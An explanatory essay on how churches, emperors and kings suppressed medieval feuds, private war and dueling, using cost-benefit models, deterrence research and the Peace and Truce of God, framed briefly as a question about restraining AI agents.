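# How Private Warfare, Feuding and Dueling Were Suppressed, and Whether the Same Mechanisms Could Restrain AI Agents

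## What private war, feuding and dueling were

Private war, feuding and dueling were forms of violence that Europeans used to press claims, avenge injuries and answer insults, under rules their society recognized. In the fourteenth century, a German noble who thought a neighbor had cheated him of a toll could lawfully send that neighbor a letter of defiance and, three days later, start burning his villages. In later centuries, gentlemen fought duels over insults with swords or pistols, usually illegally but according to an agreed code. Between about 1000 and 1900, churches, emperors, kings and public opinion ended these practices, and homicide fell by a factor of ten or more.

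Historians of the state have long asked how that happened. The question now also interests people who build and regulate AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps to pursue a task, rather than only answering questions. These agents can come into conflict with each other and with people, sometimes where no court is readily available.

### Self-help and the monopoly of force

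Feuds, private wars and duels over honor are all kinds of self-help, which means enforcing one's own claim or avenging one's own injury without going through a public authority. Self-help need not be violent or illegal. In some places today, for example, the law lets a lender repossess a car without first going to court.

A monopoly of force exists when only a public authority, or those it licenses, may lawfully use violence. The sociologist Max Weber considered it a hallmark of the modern state. A country with a monopoly of force can still have many murders, but giving the victim proper notice is not a legal defense there.

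The private warfare that kings later suppressed may have arisen, or at least become respectable, during the Middle Ages. In *When Was Violence Legitimate?*, Bachrach (2026) rejects the idea of a direct progression from Germanic tribes who knew only vengeance to the modern state. He notes that Roman private law already recognized violent self-help in many circumstances, and he finds no evidence that anyone in the early medieval German kingdom except the ruler and his officials could legitimately wage war. He argues that nineteenth-century scholars invented the ancient Germanic feud and that their successors supported the idea with Icelandic sagas from the thirteenth century and later. Other historians trace the lords' wars to the decades around 1000, when the holders of new castles displaced the public order of Charlemagne's successors and used force simply because they could.

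### Who could fight, over what, and by which rules

A feud was a declared state of hostility in which one party used force against another to press a claim or avenge a wrong. Oman (2016) notes that the German word *Fehde* is somewhat narrower than the English "feud", which can also include blood vengeance. The typical *Fehde* was a fight over rights, such as the income from a court or a toll.

In principle, only holders of lordship could wage a feud of that kind, mainly nobles but also towns and church chapters. *The Noble Feud in the Later Middle Ages* (Kaminsky, 2002) describes the French rules, under which a feud also involved both sides' relatives to the fourth degree, their allies and their subjects, but not clergy, women, minors or crusaders. A relative on the defending side who wanted to stay out could summon the enemy before a lord, swear that he had never consented to the alleged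 wrong, and obtain a guarantee of peace. The attacker had to wait forty days after issuing his challenge, but his opponent could strike at once. The feud ended when the attacker either got what he had claimed or failed to.

A vendetta, or blood feud, began with a killing or a grave injury. Men of any class could fight one, and their kin shared the duty of vengeance. According to Kaminsky, it ended only when one side had exterminated the other or the two had agreed on a payment. Povolo (2015), in *Feud and Vendetta*, treats vendetta as a legal system in its own right, which states displaced partly by introducing a new kind of trial that imposed severe penalties and gave the parties little say.

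In 1616, a peasant in northern Jutland named Christen Christensen fatally wounded Jep Sørensen with a knife in a brawl over the use of a field, after a long quarrel about shares in a farm (Netterstrøm 2023). The two families promised each other peace until a jury had decided the matter. The killer's side offered wergeld, the customary payment for a dead man. The victim's uncle refused the money and asked the high court to outlaw the killer, which it did. Denmark had made private settlements of this sort illegal for commoners in 1537, but everyone involved still knew the procedure. Netterstrøm hesitates to call the case a feud because there is no sign of a chain of revenge killings, and instead calls it "feud-like behaviour".

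Some German drafters clearly had separate terms for the feud over rights and the blood feud, although Kaminsky writes that medieval people did not. Sharp (2024), in *Putting the Violence Back in the Late Medieval German Feud*, cites a 1371 regional peace agreement from the Baltic coast that covered ordinary feuds but expressly excluded "mortal enmity".

Private war, the loosest of these terms, means armed conflict between lords, towns or kin groups that no sovereign has authorized. It covers both a properly declared feud between two counts and an unannounced raid. Kaminsky objects to the phrase because it assumes a modern division between public and private that the nobles did not make. *Wars, Feuds, and Enmities* (Sharp, 2022) gives "seigneurial warfare" as the newer name. The older phrase is still useful if readers don't take "private" to mean "criminal".

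The word "duel" covers two different institutions. In a judicial duel, or trial by combat, two parties to a legal case fought under the supervision of a public authority, and the outcome counted as God's verdict. William the Conqueror regulated the custom in his *Ordinance Concerning Trials*. If an Englishman challenged a Frenchman over theft or manslaughter, the Frenchman could accept. If the Englishman would not fight, the Frenchman could clear himself by oath, with helpers who swore in his support. The judicial duel was not a form of self-help, since a court ran the procedure.

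A duel of honor was a prearranged fight over an insult between two people of standing, held under agreed rules and without a prince presiding. *Identity, Authority and Evolution of Order* (Hassani-Mahmooei and Vahabi, 2013) describes it as a private, usually illegal fight that seconds negotiated for the fighters. The sides had to be equal in number and weapons, and written codes set the details. One code that appeared at Clonmel, Ireland, in 1777 had 26 rules. The winner defended his standing among his peers but, unlike a feuding lord, gained no land or money.

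### How a German feud ran

Feuds were unusually formal in the Holy Roman Empire, the loose union of principalities, cities and lordships that covered much of central Europe. The Austrian historian Otto Brunner reconstructed their rules in a 1939 book, and most later work either builds on his model or attacks it. An orderly feud went roughly as follows.

Suppose a knight believes that a city is withholding toll income that belongs to him. To feud, he needs a claim that a court could hear, such as this one. Ideally he has already sued without success. In practice he may not have bothered, or he may sue and feud at the same time, using both to put pressure on the city.

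Next he declares his enmity by letter or herald, normally three days before he does any damage. In doing so, he formally renounces loyalty or peace toward his opponent. Emperor Charles IV put the interval into the Golden Bull, the Empire's constitutional law of 1356. In Fordham's translation, *The Golden Bull of Charles IV 1356*, the notice had to reach the opponent in person, or publicly at his regular residence, "three full days before", and good witnesses had to be able to prove it. Anyone who made war without this notice incurred infamy, and judges were to punish him as a traitor. The custom baffled foreigners such as the memoirist Philippe de Commynes, quoted in Zmora's *The Feud in Early Modern Germany*, who marveled that a single man with only a valet would defy a whole city.

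Once the three days are up, the knight and his helpers go after the city's income. They drive off livestock, burn barns, hold peasants for ransom and take tribute from villages in return for sparing them. They want to make the feud so expensive that the city will negotiate, and under the rules they should avoid killing their opponents. Peasants with no part in the quarrel suffer much of the harm, and Brunner's sharpest critic, Gadi Algazi, based his argument on this. Lords justified their rule by protecting peasants from a danger that lords themselves created, which Algazi likened to a Mafia protection racket. According to Zmora, historians of the period have found serious problems in Algazi's model but don't dispute that it was mostly peasants who suffered.

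Eventually one side tired of the fighting, and a third party, usually a high-ranking noble or prelate, brought the two together and arbitrated. Both sides swore a reconciliation and renounced every claim that arose from the fighting, so neither could later sue over damage such as a burned barn. In France the former enemies also ate and drank together and returned the letters of challenge.

How often real feuds kept to this script is a matter of sharp dispute, and some were horrific.

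### Why contemporaries regarded it as law

To a modern reader, the knight looks like a bandit who sent formal letters. Some contemporaries also saw knights as bandits; Zmora quotes a Roman cardinal who called all Germany a gang of bandits. Brunner argued that when a medieval writer called a man a "brigand", we can usually conclude only that the writer thought he was in the wrong, not that feuding as such was a crime.

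The legal view deserves to be taken seriously mainly because nobody held a monopoly of force for the feuder to break. Brunner understood the medieval idea of peace to mean that everyone securely enjoyed his rights, so a lord who used force against someone violating those rights was upholding the peace. Kaminsky adds that by the later Middle Ages nobles held the right to wage war as part of their property, alongside their lands. The closest modern parallel is war between states. A government that goes to war may be in the wrong, but we don't normally charge its soldiers with murder for fighting.

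People could also see the outcome of a feud, like that of a trial by combat, as the judgment of God. When Duke Jean IV of Brittany defied the king of France in 1373, he ended his challenge by wishing that whoever proved stronger would get what he wanted.

Rulers treated the custom as binding. In 1194 Richard I of England declined a truce with the French king, saying it would violate the customs of Poitou, where great men settled their disputes by the sword. The Golden Bull is also good evidence. In it Charles IV condemned "unjust" wars and punished people who attacked without giving notice, which would make little sense if every feud was already a crime. *The economics of feuding in late medieval Germany* (Volckart 2004) argues that feuding was also useful where no state could enforce a contract over distance. The threat of a feud helped people make credible commitments, which are promises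 that others believe because keeping them will be in the maker's interest.

Kaminsky stresses that a feud's legitimacy was formal. It came from the lord's right to fight, whether or not his claim was true. Not everyone accepted this right. Philip IV of France prohibited noble feuds in 1311 and called the custom a corruption, and lawyers trained in Roman law argued that nobody who had a sovereign could wage war. But after provincial nobles rose against the crown in 1314 and 1315, Philip's successor had to recognize the right again in several regions.

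### From Charroux to the First World War

Bishops made the first sustained attempt to limit this violence. In 989 a council at Charroux, in western France, pronounced a curse on anyone who robbed churches or the poor, or attacked unarmed clergy. German rulers followed with the public peace (*Landfriede*), which banned or limited feuding within a territory, by oath or by law. Henry IV proclaimed a four-year peace for the whole Empire in 1103. Frederick II's peace of 1235 had no end date, but it still allowed feuds that began with proper notice.

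At Worms in 1495, King Maximilian I abolished all declared feuds and told everyone with a quarrel to take it to court. Similar prohibitions had been issued since 1467, but they were temporary, and Baumbach explains in *Ewiger Landfrieden 1495* that the new one was permanent. According to the text in German History in Documents and Images' *Imperial Reform (1495)*, whoever broke the peace fell under the imperial ban, a sentence of outlawry that removed legal protection from a person and their property, so that anyone could seize both without liability.

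Feuding continued long after the ban. Carroll (2023), in *Rethinking the Feud*, finds it still widespread in German lands at the end of the sixteenth century and dates effective control of elite violence to the early decades of the eighteenth. In Denmark, by contrast, Netterstrøm reports that large-scale noble feuding stopped after 1536, even though nobles kept their formal right to declare a feud until 1660.

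Dueling, meanwhile, was spreading. Hassani-Mahmooei and Vahabi outline its history. Italian writers developed the theory of the duel of honor between the 1360s and about 1560, and French aristocrats took up dueling enthusiastically in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The English copied the French, then gave it up in the first half of the nineteenth century. In Germany dueling reached something of a peak at the end of that century, and in France it continued until the First World War.

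These dates are hard to explain with a single cause. Dueling flourished in France while the monarchy was growing stronger, and in Germany long after the legal feud had gone, which suggests that stronger states were not enough to stop private violence. Hassani-Mahmooei and Vahabi take the disappearance of the duel as the mark of a completed monopoly of force, but to explain the timing they also rely on the duelists' group identity and the army's place within the state. Carroll sees grounds for thinking that dueling arrived in Germany as part of a general rise in violence, which casts doubt on the idea that nobles traded large feuds for small, orderly duels. Private war, feuding and dueling may have ended for overlapping reasons, but that needs evidence.

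### What different kinds of evidence can show

There are several kinds of evidence, each with an obvious gap. Theorists can use a formal model, in which imaginary fighters weigh gains against losses, to work out whether a proposed cause would have been enough to stop the fighting, but not whether it did. Canons, oaths and statutes record what bishops and kings wanted. When a ruler kept reissuing the same ban, people were probably ignoring it, so historians need court records and chronicles to find out what happened.

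Comparing France, England and Scotland helps show how private violence was suppressed, because their kings used different methods, but a pattern across only three kingdoms could easily be coincidence. Homicide counts show the trend in killing over centuries, but they combine tavern stabbings with vengeance killings and don't show why killing declined. Statistical studies can sometimes isolate one cause if there is a good historical comparison.

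Studying living people can be more informative than studying archives. Fieldworkers have studied self-help in places where the state arrived late or withdrew. In the laboratory, researchers can change one rule of a game and see how revenge changes, but the stakes are small and the players have lost only a little money.

Experiments with AI agents give the most direct evidence on whether any of these mechanisms would work on machines, and the rules that companies and governments now apply to agents show what people have tried so far. The historical evidence can suggest which mechanisms are worth testing, but it can't show whether they would work on AI agents, because several of them worked by threatening people's kin, villages or bodies, and an AI agent has none of these.

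## Models of when private violence pays

A noble with a grievance could fight, go to court or drop the matter. Economists model this kind of choice by putting a rough value on each option and assuming that people pick the best one. Real knights also acted out of pride and on poor information, but the model is still useful for working out which changes could have stopped the fighting and how big they needed to be.

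### The choice as an inequality

In the model, a person fights if

qV + R − c − pF > max(0, seV − k)

The left side is the expected payoff from fighting. V is the value of the claim, and q is the chance of winning it by force. R is the standing a person gains, or avoids losing, by fighting. Fighting also brings a loss c and, with probability p, a penalty F.

The right side is the payoff from the better of the two peaceful options. Dropping the matter yields zero. A lawsuit costs k and yields V only if the court finds for the claimant (probability s) and someone then enforces the judgment (probability e).

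Suppose a knight claims a toll worth 100 from a city. He has an even chance of winning whether he feuds or sues, so q and s are both 0.5. A feud would cost him 30 and a lawsuit 10, and his reputation isn't at stake. Without penalties, the feud is worth 50 − 30 = 20. If only four judgments in ten take effect (e = 0.4), the lawsuit is worth 20 − 10 = 10, so he fights. If every judgment takes effect (e = 1), the lawsuit is worth 50 − 10 = 40, so he sues. He switches from feuding to suing once e passes 0.6.

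A ruler who can't improve enforcement can penalize feuding instead. If e stays at 0.4, the expected penalty has to exceed 10, the difference in value between the feud and the lawsuit. With a fine of 200, the knight's chance of paying it has to exceed 5%. Even a bad court makes a ban easier to enforce, because with no court the knight's alternative is worth nothing and the chance has to exceed 10%.

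If feuding would gain the knight more than 20 in reputation, he prefers it even to a court that enforces every judgment. A duel over an insult is the extreme case, because V is close to zero and nearly all of the payoff is R. (One economic model treats dueling as a screening device, a risky test of qualities that peers can't otherwise see.) So better courts should end feuds over tolls long before they end duels, which is at least consistent with German dueling outliving the legal feud.

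### What the threat of a feud was good for

The inequality describes a dispute that has already begun, and in such a dispute feuding looks like pure waste. But whether the city withholds the toll in the first place depends on what it expects the knight to do.

The core of Volckart's argument is that the threat of private violence made commitments credible. Late medieval Germany had no state to enforce contracts and, in his view, no law merchant, a body of commercial law that traders could have used to make each other comply. A seller might deliver cloth in spring for payment in autumn. By autumn the buyer has the cloth and little reason to pay, unless he expects the seller to come after his cattle. Both know this in spring, so the threat makes the sale possible. Volckart also thinks people generally respected the rules that restricted feuding, which is harder to reconcile with the more horrific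 feuds on record.

Broman and Vanberg (2022) formally model the same idea in *Feuding, arbitration, and the emergence of an independent judiciary*. In their models, feuding supports cooperation by deterring people from exploiting each other. Two credible commitment problems limit how well this works, for militarily weak and strong actors alike.

The toll example shows both problems in simple form. A weak knight with a 20% chance of winning would lose 10 on average by feuding, so nobody believes his threat and anyone can cheat him. A strong knight with an 80% chance would gain 50 on average, so everyone believes his. But he can't credibly promise to leave people alone if they have done him no wrong, because feuding over an invented claim would gain him just as much.

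Arbitration can help even if the arbitrator has no soldiers. Broman and Vanberg find that it provides information that makes the wronged party's threat more credible. For instance, the weak knight's neighbors may stay out of the quarrel because they can't tell who is lying about the toll. If a respected bishop investigates and finds for the knight, some of them may join him. If that raises his chance of winning from 20% to 50%, his feud becomes worth 20, and the city has a reason to pay before the feud starts.

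*Arbitration in Anarchy*, by Ferejohn, Ginsburg and Holden (2020), is less encouraging. Without a state, they argue, arbitration works only if both parties want to take part, the loser prefers complying to fighting on, and the arbitrator benefits. A settlement the loser will accept has to reflect what each side could win by force. The arbitrator is therefore partly measuring each side's strength, which gives people a reason to acquire more.

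In the model by Ferejohn and colleagues, players first decide whether to invest in becoming strong and then dispute a prize with a random opponent. More players invest when arbitration is available. Weak players who have learned nothing about their opponent then fight less often, but Ferejohn and colleagues can't say whether the total amount of fighting goes up or down. One of their examples is the New York mafia families, who set up the Commission after a gang war in the 1930s to settle disputes and allocate territory. It reduced the conflict between families without ending it.

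A court that can enforce its judgments changes more. If two evenly matched opponents fight over 100 and spend 30 each, each can expect 20. In a court with full enforcement, they spend 10 each and can expect 40. The strong knight expects 50 from a feud, so he is harder to win over. He may still come out ahead if people who used to avoid him now lend him money because the court can make him repay it. Broman and Vanberg show that moving to formal, coercive justice can benefit everyone, and they use this to explain why the Holy Roman Empire created its Imperial Chamber Court.

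### Why a ban without a court can backfire

Suppose a feud would cost the city 60 in burned barns and stolen cattle, on top of an even chance of losing the toll. Withholding the toll would then gain the city 50 on average and cost it 60, so it pays the knight and no feud takes place.

If the emperor enforces a ban on feuding but the courts still enforce only four judgments in ten, the knight has to sue. The city expects to lose 20 to him and spend 10 on lawyers, so withholding the toll now leaves it 70 ahead. There would have been no feud even without the ban, and the ban gives the city a good reason to cheat.

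Stronger enforcement only partly solves this. If every judgment takes effect but the court rules for the knight only half the time, the city still gains 40 by cheating. To match the old deterrent, the court would have to uphold a good claim nearly every time or award damages on top of the toll.

The threat that enforces honest debts also works for extortion. Suppose the knight has made up his claim. Refusing him would still cost the city 110 on average, half the toll plus the damage, so it does better to pay the 100. Whether a ban increases wrongdoing overall therefore depends on how many feuds, and threats of feuds, rested on good claims, which cannot be determined from a model. Scholars who believed in an ancient Germanic feud credited the fear of family vengeance with keeping order. Bachrach's criticism of them is a reminder that a system that could have deterred wrongdoing may not have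 done so, or may not even have existed.

### Anarchy and the arrival of an enforcer

*Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) models anarchy as a system in which participants seize and defend resources without regulation from above. Each participant divides effort between producing and fighting. Anarchy can be stable only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. Otherwise it gives way to formless disorder or to a more organized system, such as a hierarchy.

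The returns to fighting depend on how decisive an advantage in arms is. *Anarchy* (Skaperdas 2005) sets out the most common model, in which two sides hold arms G₁ and G₂, and the chance that side 1 wins is G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ). The exponent m measures decisiveness. A side with twice its opponent's arms wins 59% of the time if m is 0.5, 67% if m is 1 and 80% if m is 2. Skaperdas suggests that m was higher for the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War than for medieval feudal levies. If so, private war might have ended largely because small lords could no longer hold out, regardless of the law.

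That conclusion depends on treating each side as a single actor. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, also models each group member's incentive to leave the fighting to the others. In this model, fighting and production can coexist stably even when an advantage in arms is highly decisive. Relatives in feuding parties likewise looked for ways to stay out of the fighting, so better artillery may not have been enough to end feuds.

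Skaperdas's model also suggests why a poor knight would take on a rich city. The less productive side arms more heavily because it gives up less output by doing so. Suppose m is 1, the city is four times as productive as the knight, and neither runs out of resources. The city then buys half as many arms as the knight and wins only a third of the time. Skaperdas warns against taking this too literally, since under other assumptions the richer side is also stronger.

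Most armed opponents should settle, because fighting is destructive and risky. In the toll dispute, the knight expects 20 from a feud, while the city expects to end up 10 worse off than if it had paid, so both prefer any split of the 100 that gives the knight more than 20. They may still fight if they disagree about their relative strength. Even if they never fight, they have paid for the weapons. A fall in killings doesn't necessarily mean people have stopped relying on self-help.

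Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, explains why a man with an army might impose peace on people without their asking. In a small band, each family gets a large share of the benefit of keeping order, so voluntary agreement can work. In a society of a million, a typical person gets only about a millionth of the benefit but bears the full burden of whatever he contributes.

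Olson found his alternative in the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who fought bandits unusually hard in the 1920s. Warlords taxed people heavily, but most of Feng's subjects apparently much preferred him to the bandits. A roving bandit takes what he can and leaves, but a "stationary bandit" robs the same people every year, so he wants them alive and productive and stops others from robbing them. Olson calls this an encompassing interest. A ruler who receives a third of any rise in his subjects' income will spend on public order until the last coin spent raises that income by three. By this logic, a king who taxed peasants had his own reason to stop knights from burning the peasants' barns.

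### When the enforcer is the predator

The same self-interest leads Olson's ruler to raise taxes until any further increase would reduce his revenue. If he expects a short reign, he gains more by confiscating property outright. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson's argument depends on the ruler being something like a profit-maximizer, and that Stalin and Mao were not.

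Treating the state as a contract doesn't solve this problem, because a ruler who has the monopoly of coercion has little or no incentive to keep his side of the bargain, as Boix (2014) points out in *State Building in Historical Perspective*. Tilly goes further in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, calling war making and state making "quintessential protection rackets with the advantage of legitimacy".

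*The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2006) starts with a model of peasants and bandits. Each peasant divides one unit of effort between farming and guarding what he grows. In the simplest example, he spends half of it on guarding and keeps half of his crop, which leaves him a quarter of what he could have had in safety. Half the population turns to banditry, since bandits end up with as much as peasants.

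Then a ruler hires guards, who eliminate banditry completely. He would look successful if robberies were the only measure, but he is better at taking crops than the bandits were. Peasants now spend two thirds of their effort protecting themselves from him and end up with about 15% of their potential income instead of 25%. If the elite corps that keeps the ruler in power makes up more than a sixth of the population, total output is also lower than under anarchy.

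Competition between lords doesn't help peasants in this model, because the peasants can't leave. Lords have no reason to attract them with lower taxes, so they compete by hiring warriors to take each other's land. New lords keep entering until ruling pays hardly better than farming, and by then output has fallen almost to its level under anarchy. Peasants would do best if they governed themselves. But people tend to leave protection to others, which keeps self-governing communities small, and small communities surrounded by predatory lords have to spend too much on defense. Konrad and Skaperdas find no long-run equilibrium in which self-governing communities survive.

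The model's assumption that peasants can't leave matters a great deal. In *No Utopia*, Volckart (2002) studies medieval central European governments that competed without territorial monopolies. He finds that competition created a high demand for military security, as the model would predict, but also for labor. Lords who needed workers may have had to treat them better than the model's lords do.

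The most promising way to restrain an enforcer is to put a higher authority above it. Skaperdas gives the example of the security company Brinks, whose guards could easily extort money from their clients. Social norms restrain them, and so does the risk of being sued and jailed. Courts need limits too. Clark and Vanberg (2023), in *Courts*, note that early dispute resolvers had little power to impose a judgment, so a biased one could do only limited harm, and that limits on judges matter more as courts gain coercive power. A monopoly of force also creates a new conflict over who holds it. Li, Roland and Xie (2023), in *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers*, question whether such a monopoly is enough to secure civil peace.

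### Deterrence, prevention and the certainty of punishment

A ruler who fines a knight for burning a village is using deterrence, which discourages an act by punishing it afterwards. If he instead pulls down the knight's castle before the raid, he is using prevention, which makes an act impossible or stops it before it takes effect. Prison does some of both, because people fear being sent there and can't carry out raids while locked up.

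Deterrence only works on someone who knows about the penalty, minds it and thinks it's likely to happen. Prevention requires none of this, but the ruler has to act in time, and he may have to restrain people who would never have done anything wrong. The difference is important for AI agents because a company can cut off an agent's access to a payment system whether or not the agent cares about being punished.

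In the inequality, the certainty and severity of a penalty matter equally, so a 5% chance of a penalty of 200 deters as much as a 50% chance of a penalty of 20. To separate the two effects, Durlauf and Nagin hold the expected sentence constant and ask what happens when punishment becomes more likely but shorter.

Research on modern crime suggests that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. In *Deterrence*, Nagin argues that the part of certainty that matters is the chance of being caught, relying on five studies that he finds convincing. In a randomized trial, Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski found that the imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay overdue fines. Harsher sentences had much less effect. Helland and Tabarrok studied Californians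 who faced 25 years or more for a third serious offense, and found arrest rates about 20% lower than in a comparable group. Raphael and Ludwig found no apparent effect from much harsher sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia. Two studies of young people reaching the age at which they are tried as adults also found no convincing drop in offending.

One explanation is that an arrest does harm whatever the sentence, because family and friends disapprove and the person may lose a job. Suppose the fine is 100, the social harm of being caught is equivalent to losing another 100, and the chance of being caught is 10%. Doubling the fine raises the expected loss from 20 to 30, while doubling the chance raises it to 40. Nagin also thinks that each extra year on an already long sentence adds little deterrence. Nobody can pay more than he has, so if the knight in the toll example owns only 50,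 the chance of losing it has to exceed 20% before he prefers the weak court to a feud.

It isn't clear how well this applies to nobles. The stigma of arrest depends on living among people who disapprove of the crime. A gentleman whose friends admired him for dueling might have gained standing from a short prison term, so more certain punishment could have made dueling more attractive.

### Seven mechanisms

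The inequality and related models suggest seven ways private violence could have stopped being worthwhile. Penalties raise pF. Usable courts raise s and e or lower k. A ruler with superior force lowers a feuder's chance of winning or raises his costs. If e is 0.4, the knight gives up feuding once his chance of winning falls below 40%.

Liability of superiors means holding a lord, employer, owner or developer answerable for harm done by those under them. It penalizes someone who is easier to find, has more to lose and can restrain those doing the fighting. Loss of the reputational reward lowers R, possibly below zero if peers come to despise fighters. Gains from trade discourage fighting, because fighting ends a profitable relationship. If the knight would lose more than 10 in business with the city by fighting, even the weak court becomes the better option.

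Learned self-restraint doesn't fit the inequality very well. A person who has acquired it doesn't seriously consider violence, even when violence would pay.

| Mechanism | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Violence falls soon after rulers start catching offenders, and most where capture is likeliest | Violence falls before anyone enforces the ban, or continues despite regular punishment |
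| Usable courts | Lawsuits replace feuds, first where judgments take effect | Feuds end where courts remain slow and weak |
| Superior force | Feuds end once rulers can capture castles, and resume when their armies leave | Feuds end under rulers too weak to defeat their nobles |
| Liability of superiors | Followers commit less violence once their lords must pay for it | Lords pay, or disown their followers, and the violence continues |
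| Loss of the reputational reward | Peers begin to mock or shun fighters, and fighting declines without new penalties | Fighting declines while peers still admire it |
| Gains from trade | Trading partners fight less than other neighbors do, and fight more when trade collapses | People often fight those they depend on most |
| Learned self-restraint | People stay peaceful even when nobody could catch them | Violence returns quickly when the state withdraws |

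Gains from trade may not be enough to prevent violence. *Reputation as a common source of cooperation and violent conflict*, an article on the early modern German nobility, finds that most feuds broke out between people who were closely related and depended on each other socially and economically. The proposed explanation is that the reputation that made a noble a good partner could also drive him to fight. So trade may restrain violence only among people who don't lose standing by backing down.

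The effects of penalties, courts and superior force are hard to separate, because a king who gained one often gained the others at about the same time. The most informative cases are those where only one was introduced. The bishops who tried to limit private war around the year 1000 are fairly close to such a case, since they could threaten a lord with damnation but had few soldiers to use against him.

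## The Peace and Truce of God in canons, oaths and chronicles

In 989 the archbishop of Bordeaux and his fellow bishops met at the abbey of Charroux and threatened to excommunicate certain kinds of robber. Over the next century, bishops across much of France and Catalonia issued similar rules. Historians sort these rules into two types. The Peace of God protected particular people and property, such as clergy, peasants, churches and livestock, all year round. The Truce of God protected everyone, including knights, but only on set days and seasons.

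Neither device abolished private war. A lord who attacked another lord's armed men on a permitted day usually broke no rule at all.

### Whom the Peace protected

The bishops at Charroux agreed on three canons, or church laws, translated in Internet Medieval Sourcebook's *Peace of God* (1996). They pronounced anathema, a solemn curse, on anyone who broke into or robbed a church, and on anyone who robbed a peasant or other poor person of a sheep, ox, ass, cow, goat or pig. They also threatened to excommunicate anyone who attacked a clergyman, unless the clergyman was carrying arms or had brought the attack on himself. In every case the offender could escape the penalty by making satisfaction, which normally meant returning what he had taken or paying for the harm.

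This is a narrow list. None of the three canons covers killing a peasant or burning down his house.

Later versions went further. Warriors who swore the 1023 oath in *Serment de paix à Beauvais* promised not to seize peasants or merchants, take their money, hold them for ransom or whip them to get their food. They also promised to leave horses and mules in the pastures alone. German feuders later used much the same tactics to make their enemies negotiate, so a lord who kept this oath gave up most of his ways of hurting an opponent through the opponent's peasants. But a warrior could still attack unarmed clergy if he had a complaint against them, or if they had wronged him and refused to make amends within fifteen days.

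### How the Truce grew

The earliest surviving Truce comes from a council in a meadow at Toulouges, near Perpignan, in 1027. Soler i Ibáñez (2020) describes its terms in *La Pau i Treva, un element clau en el naixement*. Nobody in the diocese could attack an enemy between the ninth hour of Saturday, about mid-afternoon, and the first hour of Monday, so that everyone could keep Sunday properly. The ban covered roughly 39 of the week's 168 hours. The council also protected families on their way to or from church, men accompanying women, and buildings within thirty paces of a church.

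The bishops had issued similar statutes about five years earlier, and the council of 1027 began by checking whether people had obeyed them. According to the Latin record, quoted in *Problemas cronologicos del movimiento de Paz y Tregua catalan del siglo XI*, people had trampled on nearly all of the rules and then forgotten them, so the council issued them again.

Bishops soon extended the truce to more of the week. At a council in Vic that Soler i Ibáñez dates to 1030, they moved the start to Thursday evening and had church bells announce it. By about 1040 the truce started on Wednesday evening, and fighting was banned for about 108 hours a week. Archbishop Raimbaud of Arles, in *Letter of the bishops of southern France to the clergy of Italy*, gave a reason for each day. Thursday honored Christ's ascension, Friday his death, Saturday his time in the tomb and Sunday his resurrection.

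In 1054 a council at Narbonne went furthest in principle, ruling that "No Christian should kill another Christian", because doing so shed the blood of Christ. First Things' *Peace of God, Truce of God* explains that the Peace had left armed men free to fight each other, whereas the bishops now treated shedding Christian blood as a sin in itself. Taken literally, the canon would have ended private war among Christians. But church leaders kept renewing the Truce, which would have been pointless if they had expected anyone to take the canon literally. Pope Urban II renewed it at Clermont in 1095, at the council where he launched the First Crusade. According to *The Truce of God* (2018), that council also put widows, orphans, merchants and laborers under the Church's protection.

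### How many days were left for fighting

One of the fullest versions of the Truce comes from Thérouanne, in Flanders. Ott's *The Peace-Pact of Drogo, bishop of Thérouanne, and Baldwin, Count of Flanders* (2008) dates it to sometime between 1035 and 1067. The truce ran every week from sunset on Wednesday to sunrise on Monday, and every day during three seasons: from Advent to a week after Epiphany, from the start of Lent to a week after Easter, and from Rogations, a spring feast, to a week after Pentecost.

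The text is precise enough for us to count the days left for fighting. We can assume an ordinary year in which Easter falls on April 8, Lent starts on Ash Wednesday, and Rogations starts on the Monday before Ascension Day. A day counts as open if fighting was allowed from sunrise to sunset.

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Mondays, Tuesdays and Wednesdays in the year | 157 |
| Less those from January 1 to 13 and December 2 to 31 | −19 |
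| Less those from February 21 to April 15 | −22 |
| Less those from May 14 to June 3 | −9 |
| Open days left | 107 |

So a full Truce left about 107 days for fighting, or 29% of the year. The least certain assumption is the date of Rogations. The older translation in Internet Medieval Sourcebook's *Truce of God* puts it on the Monday before Ascension, but Ott gives April 25. Ott's date would leave 100 days in this example and about 95 in a year with a late Easter. The figure often repeated for the twelfth century is about eighty days, which would require banning fighting for another few weeks, such as on saints' feasts.

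In the example, 78 of the 107 open days fall between early June and the end of November, when the weather was good for campaigning and there were crops to burn. But no open period lasted longer than three days and the two nights between them, so a knight had time to raid a village but couldn't lawfully keep up a siege.

A rule based on the calendar also made violations easy to recognize, because neighbors could usually tell whether it was Friday even when they couldn't tell which side was right about a toll. Easy recognition matters a lot when enforcement depends on many people acting together.

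### Enforcement by oath and curse

The bishops began by gathering a crowd before the relics of saints. In *The Journey of the Body of St. Junianus*, Letaldus of Micy tells how monks carried their patron's remains to Charroux, where people had gathered from Poitou, the Limousin and neighboring regions. He reports miracles along the way. At one stop, local people fenced off the spot where the relics had rested, and a wild bull that charged the fence fell dead. Letaldus was writing to glorify the saint, so his account is poor evidence of what happened, but it shows what kind of protection the monks wanted people to believe in.

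Warriors then swore to keep the peace in front of saints they feared and neighbors who would remember the oath. Sometimes they also handed over hostages as security, as the duke of Aquitaine and other lords did at a council in Poitiers in the early eleventh century.

Anyone who broke the peace and refused to make amends faced excommunication. At Toulouges, according to Soler i Ibáñez, this meant no Christian could eat or drink with him, greet him or talk to him, except about making amends. The clergy were to pray for him for three months. If he still refused, they condemned him with the curse of Judas, and if he died unrepentant he got no church burial and no prayers. At Thérouanne, priests cursed peace-breakers every Sunday. Anyone who knowingly helped an excommunicated person came under the same sentence. If a thief died before making amends, his body had to stay where it lay until his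 relatives compensated the victim.

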